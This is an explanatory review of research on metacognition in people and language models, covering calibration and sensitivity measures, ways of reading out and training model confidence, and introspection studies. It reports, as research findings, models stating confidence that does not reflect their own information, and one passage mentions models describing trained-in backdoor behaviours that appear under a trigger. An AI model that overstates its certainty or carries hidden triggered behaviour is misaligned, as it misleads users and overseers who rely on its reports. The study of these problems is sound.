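# Mark Steyvers on metacognition and uncertainty communication in humans and language models

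## What metacognition is and how it is measured

Metacognition means monitoring, assessing and regulating one's own thinking and knowledge. A student uses it when she decides she knows a chapter well enough to stop revising, and a doctor uses it when he asks for a second opinion. Psychologists usually study it by asking people a question and then asking how sure they are of the answer. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many people take advice from them and need a way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

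Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, studies metacognition in both people and language models. Megan Peters, in the same department, studies it in people. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares the research on the two, with attention to people who work with language models. The review came out as a preprint in April 2025 and, after revision, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that November.

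Steyvers and Peters distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which people often conflate in everyday speech. Uncertainty is a system's internal representation of the possible answers or outcomes, whether or not the system expresses it. Confidence is an evaluation of how likely one's own answer is to be correct. For example, the uncertainty of someone asked for the capital of Australia may include both Canberra and Sydney, with a lean towards Canberra. If she then answers "Canberra" and gives herself a 70% chance of being right, that estimate is her confidence.

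For language models, it also helps to distinguish three kinds of confidence. Researchers infer implicit confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens (words or pieces of words), or from how consistently it answers when asked again. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in words or as a number. User confidence, which Steyvers has measured in separate experiments, is a person's estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

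### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the agreement between the level of confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If someone says "75% sure" about a hundred answers and 75 of them turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level. Computer scientists usually boil this down to the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

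ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here bin k holds nₖ of the N answers, and 0 is a perfect score.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Only the order matters for this, not the level. The common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (psychologists write AUROC2). To compute it, take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, count the pairs in which the correct answer received the higher confidence, and let ties count as half:

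AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (number correct × number incorrect)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get six right. System A attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. All ten answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. All 24 pairs are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. System B gives 0.95 to its six correct answers and 0.85 to its four wrong ones. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which makes the AUC 1. But the ECE, with the two groups in separate bins, is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37, which is terrible. (Bins wide enough to hold both groups would give 0.31, so ECE also depends a little on where the researcher draws the lines.)

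Neither property implies the other, and the lack of each causes a different problem for users. A user of System A can expect four errors in ten answers but can't tell which answers are wrong. System B reports 85% confidence in answers that are all wrong. System B is easier to repair, though, because anyone who has noticed the pattern can read 0.95 as "right" and 0.85 as "wrong". Relabelling can't fix System A, because its single number doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

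A combined score can hide this. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, discuss a case much like System B, and also the Brier score, which forecasters use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. System A scores 0.24 and System B about 0.29, so System A does better even though it has no sensitivity.

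### Why accuracy gets in the way

Steyvers and Peters illustrate both ideas by plotting results for two real models. GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4.1 mini that Steyvers and colleagues had fine-tuned to state its confidence had an AUC of 0.83 on trivia. AUC also tends to rise when a system gets better at the task itself, so these numbers alone don't show that the second model is better at judging its own answers.

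Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, makes the reason clear. Imagine a task with two possible answers, S1 and S2. Each item produces some internal evidence, a point on a line. S1 items and S2 items produce two overlapping bell curves, and the observer answers S2 whenever the evidence falls above a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and researchers estimate it from the answers:

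d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of S2 items that the observer calls S2, and the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 items that she calls S2. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve.

A sensible observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the cut-off. When the curves are far apart, most errors fall close to the cut-off, where confidence is low, so confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors quite well. It can't do so if the curves coincide, because errors then lie as far from the cut-off as correct answers do. Fleming and Lau describe this extreme case: someone who performs at chance is right only by luck, and so can't tell by introspection which answers are correct.

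AUC depends heavily on d′ even when self-monitoring is ideal, meaning that the observer uses all of the evidence when rating confidence. If she also has no bias towards either answer, the model predicts an AUC of about 0.66 at d′ = 1, where she gets 69% of items right, and about 0.80 at d′ = 2, where she gets 84% right.

Psychology's main remedy is meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, researchers can divide it by d′ to get the M-ratio, a measure of efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. If the observer with d′ = 2 had an AUC of 0.66, her meta-d′ would be about 1 and her M-ratio about 0.5. Of the sensitivity measures that Steyvers and Peters discuss, meta-d′ is the only one they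 say is not contaminated by accuracy.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) ran five studies that gave people and chatbots the same tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what quick sketches showed, answering trivia questions with "more than" or "fewer than" a given number, and answering two-option questions about an unnamed university whose data were not public. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score. Between 106 and 502 people took part in each study. The chatbots did the tasks in ordinary chat sessions, ranging from nine or ten weekly sessions per model for football to 100 sessions per model in the last two studies.

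Each cell below shows the share of correct answers and then the AUC for item-by-item confidence, pooled over all participants or sessions. The chatbot versions changed from study to study.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard/Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 60.6%, 0.52 | 66.4%, 0.55 | 56.7%, 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 40.6%, 0.58 | 57.8%, 0.75 | 68.1%, 0.58 | – | – |
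| Sketches | 61.9%, 0.79 | 62.5%, 0.76 | 4.7%, 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 52.4%, 0.50 | 62.8%, 0.57 | 44.6%, 0.62 | 73.5%, 0.65 | 59.8%, 0.48 |
| University | 51.5%, 0.52 | 54.3%, 0.54 | 55.6%, 0.58 | 64.3%, 0.52 | 47.0%, 0.54 |

Cash and colleagues measured calibration by the gap between estimated and actual total scores, which is a coarser measure than ECE. The models did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in seven. Both people and models tended to be overconfident. The most extreme case was Gemini on the sketch task. It predicted that it would recognise about ten of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. People's estimates on that task became more accurate once they had done it, with the average error falling from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's error grew from 1.47 to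 3.67.

The models beat people on sensitivity in 10 of 28 comparisons, tied in 14 and lost in four. Cash and colleagues conclude that people and models reach similar levels, perhaps with a slight advantage for the models.

Steyvers and Peters cite this as a parallel between people and models, but they object that the study measured sensitivity with AUC without controlling for accuracy. They added this objection in the journal version, having reported the finding without it in the preprint. Cash and colleagues themselves acknowledge that task performance partly confounds the measure.

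Differences in accuracy make AUCs much harder to compare in the trivia study. People answered 52% of questions correctly, where guessing yields 50%, so their AUC of 0.50 is roughly what a guesser with perfect self-awareness would have scored. Claude Sonnet's AUC was 0.65, but its accuracy was 73.5%, so the whole difference can't be credited to better self-monitoring. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, though, since Gemini's was below chance on the same questions and its AUC was still 0.62. Gemini's AUC is also hard to interpret because it comes from 100 sessions on the same 22 questions. A chatbot tends to repeat itself, so a few questions may account for much of the result.

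The sketches offer the fairest comparison because people and ChatGPT recognised them almost equally well. The pooled AUCs, 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, did not differ significantly. Averaging the separate AUCs for each participant or session put people ahead, 0.83 to 0.77. The models' slight advantage therefore disappears on this one matched task.

### Meta-d′ for language models

Servajean and Servajean argued in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (March 2026) that researchers should use meta-d′ for AI systems whenever the task allows it. They tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, on three two-option tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on 20,000 items in the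 first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so all three models' ratings gave information about their errors but fell short of the ideal. AUC gave much the same results when Servajean and Servajean compared different models on one task, but it was misleading across tasks. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, but their AUCs did, following d′. Over all nine combinations of model and task, AUC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek judging sentiment even had a higher AUC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral sorting speech from writing.

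This seems a good argument against comparing AUCs across tasks, but a weaker one for using meta-d′ everywhere. The method assumes that tasks have two options and that evidence follows a bell curve. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by relabelling answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but that this strains the assumptions. Much of what people ask chatbots is open-ended. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to give high or low ratings. AUC is still a fair measure when accuracy is the same on both sides, for instance when researchers compare two ways of reading confidence from the same answers.

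### When overconfidence pays

In the same study, Servajean and Servajean touched on the regulating part of metacognition. They told the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and checked whether the cut-off shifted. GPT-5 became less likely to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases.

Costs can shift confidence reports too, and this complicates the meaning of calibration. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, worked out when an observer should report high rather than low confidence if the report itself earns a reward or a penalty. Everything about the payoffs that matters goes into one quotient:

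Q = (gain from low rather than high confidence when wrong) / (gain from high rather than low confidence when right)

The best policy is to report high confidence whenever the odds of being right exceed Q. If confident errors are heavily penalized and Q is 3, the observer should report high confidence only when her chance of being right is above 75%. If Q is 1/3, the threshold drops to 25%, so she should report high confidence in some answers that are probably wrong. A researcher who did not know the payoffs would think she was overconfident, even though she had judged her chances perfectly.

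Steyvers and Peters draw on this result to warn that apparent over- or underconfidence in people may be optimal given their goals. But the result applies only to a choice between reporting "high" and "low" confidence. It doesn't justify saying "90%" when asked for an honest probability and believing 60%. It also includes only the payoffs to the person reporting. A consultant who wins clients by sounding certain may be doing what is best for herself, but a client who acts on her advice suffers the consequences when she is wrong.

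## How a language model's confidence is read out, stated and trained

Researchers have four common ways to get a confidence score from a language model. In three of them, they infer the model's implicit confidence, and in the fourth they ask the model how confident it is.

The most direct method uses token probabilities. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, including the letters A, B, C and D. Researchers take the probabilities of the four letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 350 questions each and found AUCs of about 0.75. The method needs only one pass through the model, but the developer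 has to make the probabilities available.

Open-ended questions are harder because one answer can take many forms. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", neither number measures how likely the answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by having the model answer first, then asking it in a second prompt whether that answer was true or false. The probability of "true", or P(True), is the confidence score. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. It also improved when the prompt listed many of the model's own answers to the question before asking about one of them. Steyvers and colleagues later used a version of this method with GPT-4o mini on trivia questions and got an AUC of 0.78.

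Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and compute a consistency score, the share of answers that match the most frequent one. The psychologist Asher Koriat has proposed that people's confidence arises in a similar way. The method requires only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

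Finally, researchers can ask the model how sure it is. Steyvers and Peters regard only this as the true test of metacognition, because with the other methods an outside observer works out the uncertainty and the model never has to express it. They compare these implicit methods to experiments in which rats wait longer for food when they are more confident in a decision, which is indirect evidence of metacognition. P(True) also counts as implicit, even though the researcher asks the model a question, because the researcher takes the confidence from the probabilities, not the reply.

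This distinction seems sensible because a spam filter also produces probabilities, and nobody thinks it monitors itself. But a stated number doesn't prove self-monitoring either, since a model might write "90%" just because people often do.

### Stated confidence is usually the worse guide

According to Steyvers and Peters, studies have consistently found that token probabilities track accuracy from question to question better than stated confidence does. Consistency scores can have the same advantage. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers, Belem and Smyth measured GPT-4.1 mini's consistency scores and stated confidence on the same school maths problems. The consistency scores had an AUC of 0.80, and the stated confidence 0.53, barely better than chance. On trivia the AUCs were much closer, at 0.79 for consistency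 and 0.75 for stated confidence.

Two newer results complicate this. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions and found AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra answers. The comparison is rough because three extra answers allow only a handful of different scores and the models made only nine and eight errors. Asking about the same answers with differently worded but equivalent prompts also changed stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

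Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three small open models on harder maths problems. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 to 0.36 compared with 0.68 to 0.75. This result is compatible with the older finding, which is about sensitivity rather than calibration.

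### Why the two differ

In their 2024 study, Steyvers and colleagues asked why a model with reasonably calibrated token probabilities would write explanations that don't reflect them. One of their two hypotheses is that the mismatch comes from training on human preferences. Developers show people several responses, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write more like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the model may learn to sound more convincing than it should.

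The other hypothesis is that, because a model generates text one token at a time, it follows an answer with the explanation that best fits that answer, which will usually be an assertive one. Steyvers and colleagues compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it.

Both hypotheses are about explanations, and they may not extend to numerical ratings. There is some evidence for the one about preferences. Kadavath and colleagues found that preference-trained models looked miscalibrated, although a simple adjustment to the spread of their probabilities mostly fixed this. Miao and Ungar observe that instruction-tuned models are more overconfident than their base models. But instruction tuning involves more than human preferences. Developers also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points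 out that such a reward carries no information about how confident the model should be. A model could therefore stay overconfident even if nobody had preferred a confident tone.

Miao and Ungar also looked for the mismatch inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text as thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of these activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the second up to 85%. But the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model had information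 about its likely accuracy, but its stated confidence seems to have depended largely on something else.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. The similarity reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar derived the directions by subtracting average activations instead. Their intervention is more convincing. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence, then shifted the model's activations along the confidence direction by the amount expected to produce it. When 50 ratings per question were averaged, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models fail to read out what they already represent, but caution that the result may not hold for larger models.

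They also found that the similarity turned negative, down to −0.63, when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so it's hard to see how solving the problem could be the cause. For the same reason, the finding doesn't support the idea that models become overconfident by justifying an answer they have already given.

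### Training a model to state its confidence

If the information is there, training might connect it to the stated number. Researchers have tried this since 2022, first with supervised examples and later with reinforcement learning, as the short history in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recounts. Most of this work covered a single domain or a single way of expressing confidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted to know how far the benefits spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B as follows:

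1. They asked the model each question ten times. For trivia, a second model grouped answers that meant the same thing.
2. They took the most frequent answer and its consistency score. If six of the ten answers matched, the score was 0.6.
3. They replaced the score with the accuracy they had observed at that score. On MMLU-PRO, a set of hard multiple-choice questions that mostly have ten options, a score of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.
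4. They added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the model wouldn't just memorize a few fixed values.
5. They trained the model to reply with the most frequent answer and the resulting confidence.

The target confidence for a question with consistency score s was therefore

ĉ = a(s) + ε

where a(s) is the observed accuracy and ε is the noise. The target answer was the model's own most frequent answer, whether right or wrong, so the training taught it no new facts. After training, it could answer and rate its confidence in one go, without the ten samples.

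The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini. In the first three rows, the model trained on other questions from the same set. In the last three, it trained on MMLU-PRO, GSM8K and TriviaQA together, with no questions from the new domain.

| Test questions | AUC before | AUC after | AUC of consistency score | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (expert knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
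| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | – | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Within the training domains, a single stated confidence rating became nearly as informative as ten repeated answers, and slightly more informative on trivia. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 0.21, and accuracy over the three test sets changed by 0.01, which could easily be chance. The higher AUCs therefore reflect better confidence ratings, not better answers. However, a version trained only on trivia did worse on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

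The errors before training look worse than they would in everyday use. GPT-4.1 mini often gave the same answer ten times out of ten, and Steyvers and colleagues removed many of these questions from the training and test sets to spread the consistency scores more evenly. This made the tests harder. The model's most frequent answer was right for 46% of all GSM8K problems but only 23% of those in the test set, and for trivia the figure fell from 84% to 56%. An ECE of 0.75 with 21% accuracy implies an average stated confidence of about 0.96. With the same ratings, the ECE on the full set of maths problems would have been nearer 0.5, still very bad. The errors after training should depend less on the selection, because removing questions by consistency score doesn't change the model's accuracy at each score.

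Gains were much smaller in the new domains, where AUC rose by 0.05 and ECE fell by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.17 and 0.57 in the training domains. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse for both models, with Llama's ECE rising from 0.08 to 0.18, possibly because the models had learned to state low confidence on hard questions, whereas TruthfulQA offers only two options and both models get about 80% right.

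### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. In training, the correct choice was the question with the higher consistency score. After training, GPT-4.1 mini's choices agreed with the consistency scores in 72% of MMLU-PRO pairs, up from 57%.

But training on one task did not improve performance on the other. In the new domains, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of single answers did not improve after training on comparisons (AUC changed by −0.02 and ECE by 0.00), and training on ratings made its comparisons very slightly worse. When Steyvers and colleagues trained it on both tasks, it did better at each. In the new domains, AUC was 0.03 higher and ECE 0.04 lower than after training on ratings alone, though ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.13, still above the original 0.10. Agreement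 with the consistency scores in the comparison task rose from 67% to 73%. Joint training improved Llama's ratings by similar amounts, but its agreement in the comparison task fell from 69% to 66%.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two expressions of a single uncertainty signal. Their results fit that view, but would also fit a model that has one signal and needs separate practice for each way of reporting it. They acknowledge that further work is needed to determine whether joint training creates shared representations of uncertainty or just makes existing ones easier to express.

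### Faithfulness and calibration

Steyvers and colleagues tested which parts of the procedure mattered by leaving some out. Without the noise, GPT-4.1 mini was about as well calibrated and as sensitive as before, but it used only 12 different confidence values on trivia instead of 81. Training on raw consistency scores, without converting them to observed accuracy, made calibration much worse. ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.05 on MMLU-PRO, and 0.37 instead of 0.04 on GSM8K. Sensitivity, measured by AUC, was practically the same.

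This experiment separates faithfulness from calibration. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's implicit confidence, which researchers usually estimate from the consistency of its answers, and calibrated if it matches accuracy. For example, if a model gives the same answer to a question eight times out of ten, and such answers are right 35% of the time, a stated confidence of 80% would be faithful, while 35% would be calibrated.

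Training for faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, but a perfectly faithful model will still state its misconceptions with great confidence. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models mainly for faithfulness. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence of its answer, and earns a reward when the scores are close to its implicit confidence. It also has to predict how faithful its own scores are. If an answer is more faithful than average, the training multiplies the credit for its faithfulness by 1 + Z, where

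Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

An accurate prediction can therefore double the credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, average faithfulness over ten tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen3 8B, although the models had trained on only 2,000 questions from one dataset. Self-prediction helped Qwen far more than Llama. Without it, Llama still reached 0.77 after reinforcement learning, while Qwen scored 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with prompts designed to make them express uncertainty faithfully in words.

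Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and calibration, and they included a smaller reward for calibration to reduce it. It's hard to tell how well this worked for stated confidence, because the Brier scores they report compare accuracy with implicit confidence.

Faithfulness also depends on what counts as the model's implicit confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of seven models, three ways of estimating implicit confidence gave different results for how faithful the same text was. A model may have no single internal signal for its stated confidence to match. Calibration doesn't have this problem, and a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs calibration more than faithfulness.

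### Medical questions

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) found that models often failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge, had difficulty adjusting their confidence, and missed cases where there was too little information to answer. Their dataset, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 questions, each with "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. Some questions describe fictional conditions, for which "I don't know" is the correct answer.

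Steyvers and colleagues used the same dataset and got more encouraging results. After training on both confidence tasks, with no questions from MetaMedQA, GPT-4.1 mini's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and its ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Llama improved more, with its AUC rising from 0.54 to 0.75 and its ECE falling from 0.27 to 0.05. Accuracy barely changed in either model.

So poor confidence ratings in medicine are at least partly a matter of training. But Steyvers and colleagues did not separately measure whether the models became better at spotting missing or unknowable answers, so their result doesn't address everything Griot and colleagues found. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with two newer GPT models, treats rating confidence and spotting such answers as different abilities that may not occur together. For example, a model could give well-calibrated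 ratings on ordinary cases and still choose a treatment for a disease that doesn't exist.

### Training people

Training seems to help people in a narrower way. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2022 experiment by Haddara and Rahnev on perceptual decisions, in which feedback reduced the bias in people's confidence but did not change their sensitivity. Other experiments fit this pattern. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, two groups of 82 people underestimated their performance by an average of 14.5 points at the start and 6.3 at the end. Only one group received feedback, and the size of the change differed between the groups, but bias fell significantly in both. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people became more accurate and more confident at a visual task with practice, but their sensitivity did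 not change significantly.

Steyvers and Peters suggest that stable, possibly hardwired mechanisms limit people's sensitivity, while training can change a model's. That may be right, but the people and the models received very different training. GPT-4.1 mini was trained ten times on each of up to 4,800 examples, and each example came with a target confidence based on ten independent attempts at the question. Researchers can't produce such targets for people, because people remember their first answer when they hear the question again.

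## Whether people and models have access to their own uncertainty

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate without revealing what that confidence is based on. When a person or a model gives an answer with 70% confidence, that figure may be based on something internal to the person or model, or just on how hard the question sounds.

In Koriat's self-consistency theory, a person answering a question brings several candidate answers to mind and feels surer the more they agree. If Canberra comes up every time she thinks about Australia's capital, she feels certain, but if Sydney also keeps coming to mind, she doesn't. Steyvers and Peters note that psychologists and AI researchers arrived at this idea independently. In Koriat's theory, though, the person who generates the candidates is also sensitive to their agreement. When researchers sample a model repeatedly to compute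 a consistency score, they compare the answers themselves, and the model isn't given the result.

Many researchers also believe that people form a second-order evaluation, which separately assesses the internal representations that produced their decision. In a first-order account, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. In the signal detection model, for example, confidence is the distance between the evidence and the cut-off. A second-order evaluation could explain how someone can realize an answer was wrong as soon as they give it. Not everyone agrees that people form one. Steyvers and Peters cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who report that decisions and confidence judgements contain similar amounts of computational noise, whereas a separate evaluation would presumably add more. Steyvers and Peters think language models may not form second-order evaluations unless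 their architecture supports it or they are prompted to.

### Privileged access

Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer does not have. A person with a toothache knows about it in a way that her dentist doesn't. For Steyvers and Peters, privileged access separates metacognition from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.

High metacognitive sensitivity doesn't prove privileged access. A program that can't answer trivia questions could still rate a contestant's answers, using the fact that people find obscure dates harder than capital cities. Its ratings would separate her right answers from her wrong ones fairly well without drawing on any information about the program itself. A person or a model could rate their own answers the same way. To demonstrate privileged access, a researcher has to show that a system predicts its own performance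 better than a well-informed outsider can.

Steyvers and Peters cite two studies as evidence of limited introspection in models. In one, Binder and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than another model predicted it. This comparison is appropriate because both models predict the same behaviour. But a model's ability to predict its answers is different from an ability to assess whether they are true.

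Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in certain ways, such as preferring risky choices, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies, although the training data never described them. Some of the models could also describe "backdoor" behaviours, which appear only under a particular trigger. But anyone who had read the training examples could have described these behaviours too, so this is weaker evidence of privileged access.

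Other evidence is mixed, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Steyvers co-wrote. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but the ability is fragile. GPT-5 could explain how it had weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people could, while the older GPT-4o could not. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, couldn't tell how long its own reasoning was.

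### The speaker's belief and the model's own

Steyvers and Peters also think models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from someone else's. Their evidence comes from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), which Steyvers co-wrote. The researchers showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was. The sentences used 14 expressions of uncertainty, from "almost certain" to "very unlikely", and contained statements that nobody could check. The researchers then gave ten language models the same task.

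Each response's score was the percentage of people who had chosen the same number for that expression. Always picking the most popular number would have scored 27.6, and the average person scored 17.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. The models had therefore learned what people usually mean by these expressions.

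When the statements were easy trivia, half true and half false, the models' scores fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence an average of 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For the word "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. On 400 more statements from school science, nine of the ten models again rated the speaker's confidence lower for false statements, by about 6 to 17 points.

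These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Their mistake isn't evidence that models lack access to their own beliefs. They failed to set a belief aside when answering a question about Maria, and that belief had to be active in some form to distort the answer.

### A shared sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting tested whether models have any information about their own abilities beyond what is true of language models in general. They gave 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks on general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model had to give a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer it.

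They then compared the models in pairs. For models A and B and a given question, they computed

ΔC = C(A) − C(B) and ΔP = P(A) − P(B)

where C is 1 if the model said yes and P is 1 if it got the question right, and both are otherwise 0. If models know their own strengths, the two differences should go together. When only A says it can answer, A should tend to be right and B wrong. Questions that seem easy to both models, or hard to both, cancel out. Moran and Whiting measured the agreement with Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and corrects for ties.

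The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad maths. Even these small correlations seem to come from differences in overall ability. A strong model that usually answers yes will tend to outperform a weak one that usually answers no, even if their answers carry no information about particular questions. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

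The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average was 0.072. But the effect was significant only when exactly one model in the pair had special training in reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem before reporting that they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. A user might not care, since a judgement based on an attempt can be just as helpful.

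Moran and Whiting also asked selected models for 20 judgements per question and used the share of yes answers as a graded confidence score. The table gives AUCs for how well three predictors separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The last column shows results for a simple classifier that used only surface features of the question's wording.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgements | Average of all models' judgements | Question wording |
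|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MATH (maths) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SciCode (programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

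The models' collective opinion predicted a model's performance better than that model's own judgements did in six of the seven comparisons, and equally well in the other. The classifier matched or beat the model on three benchmarks. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's judgement predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts its own.

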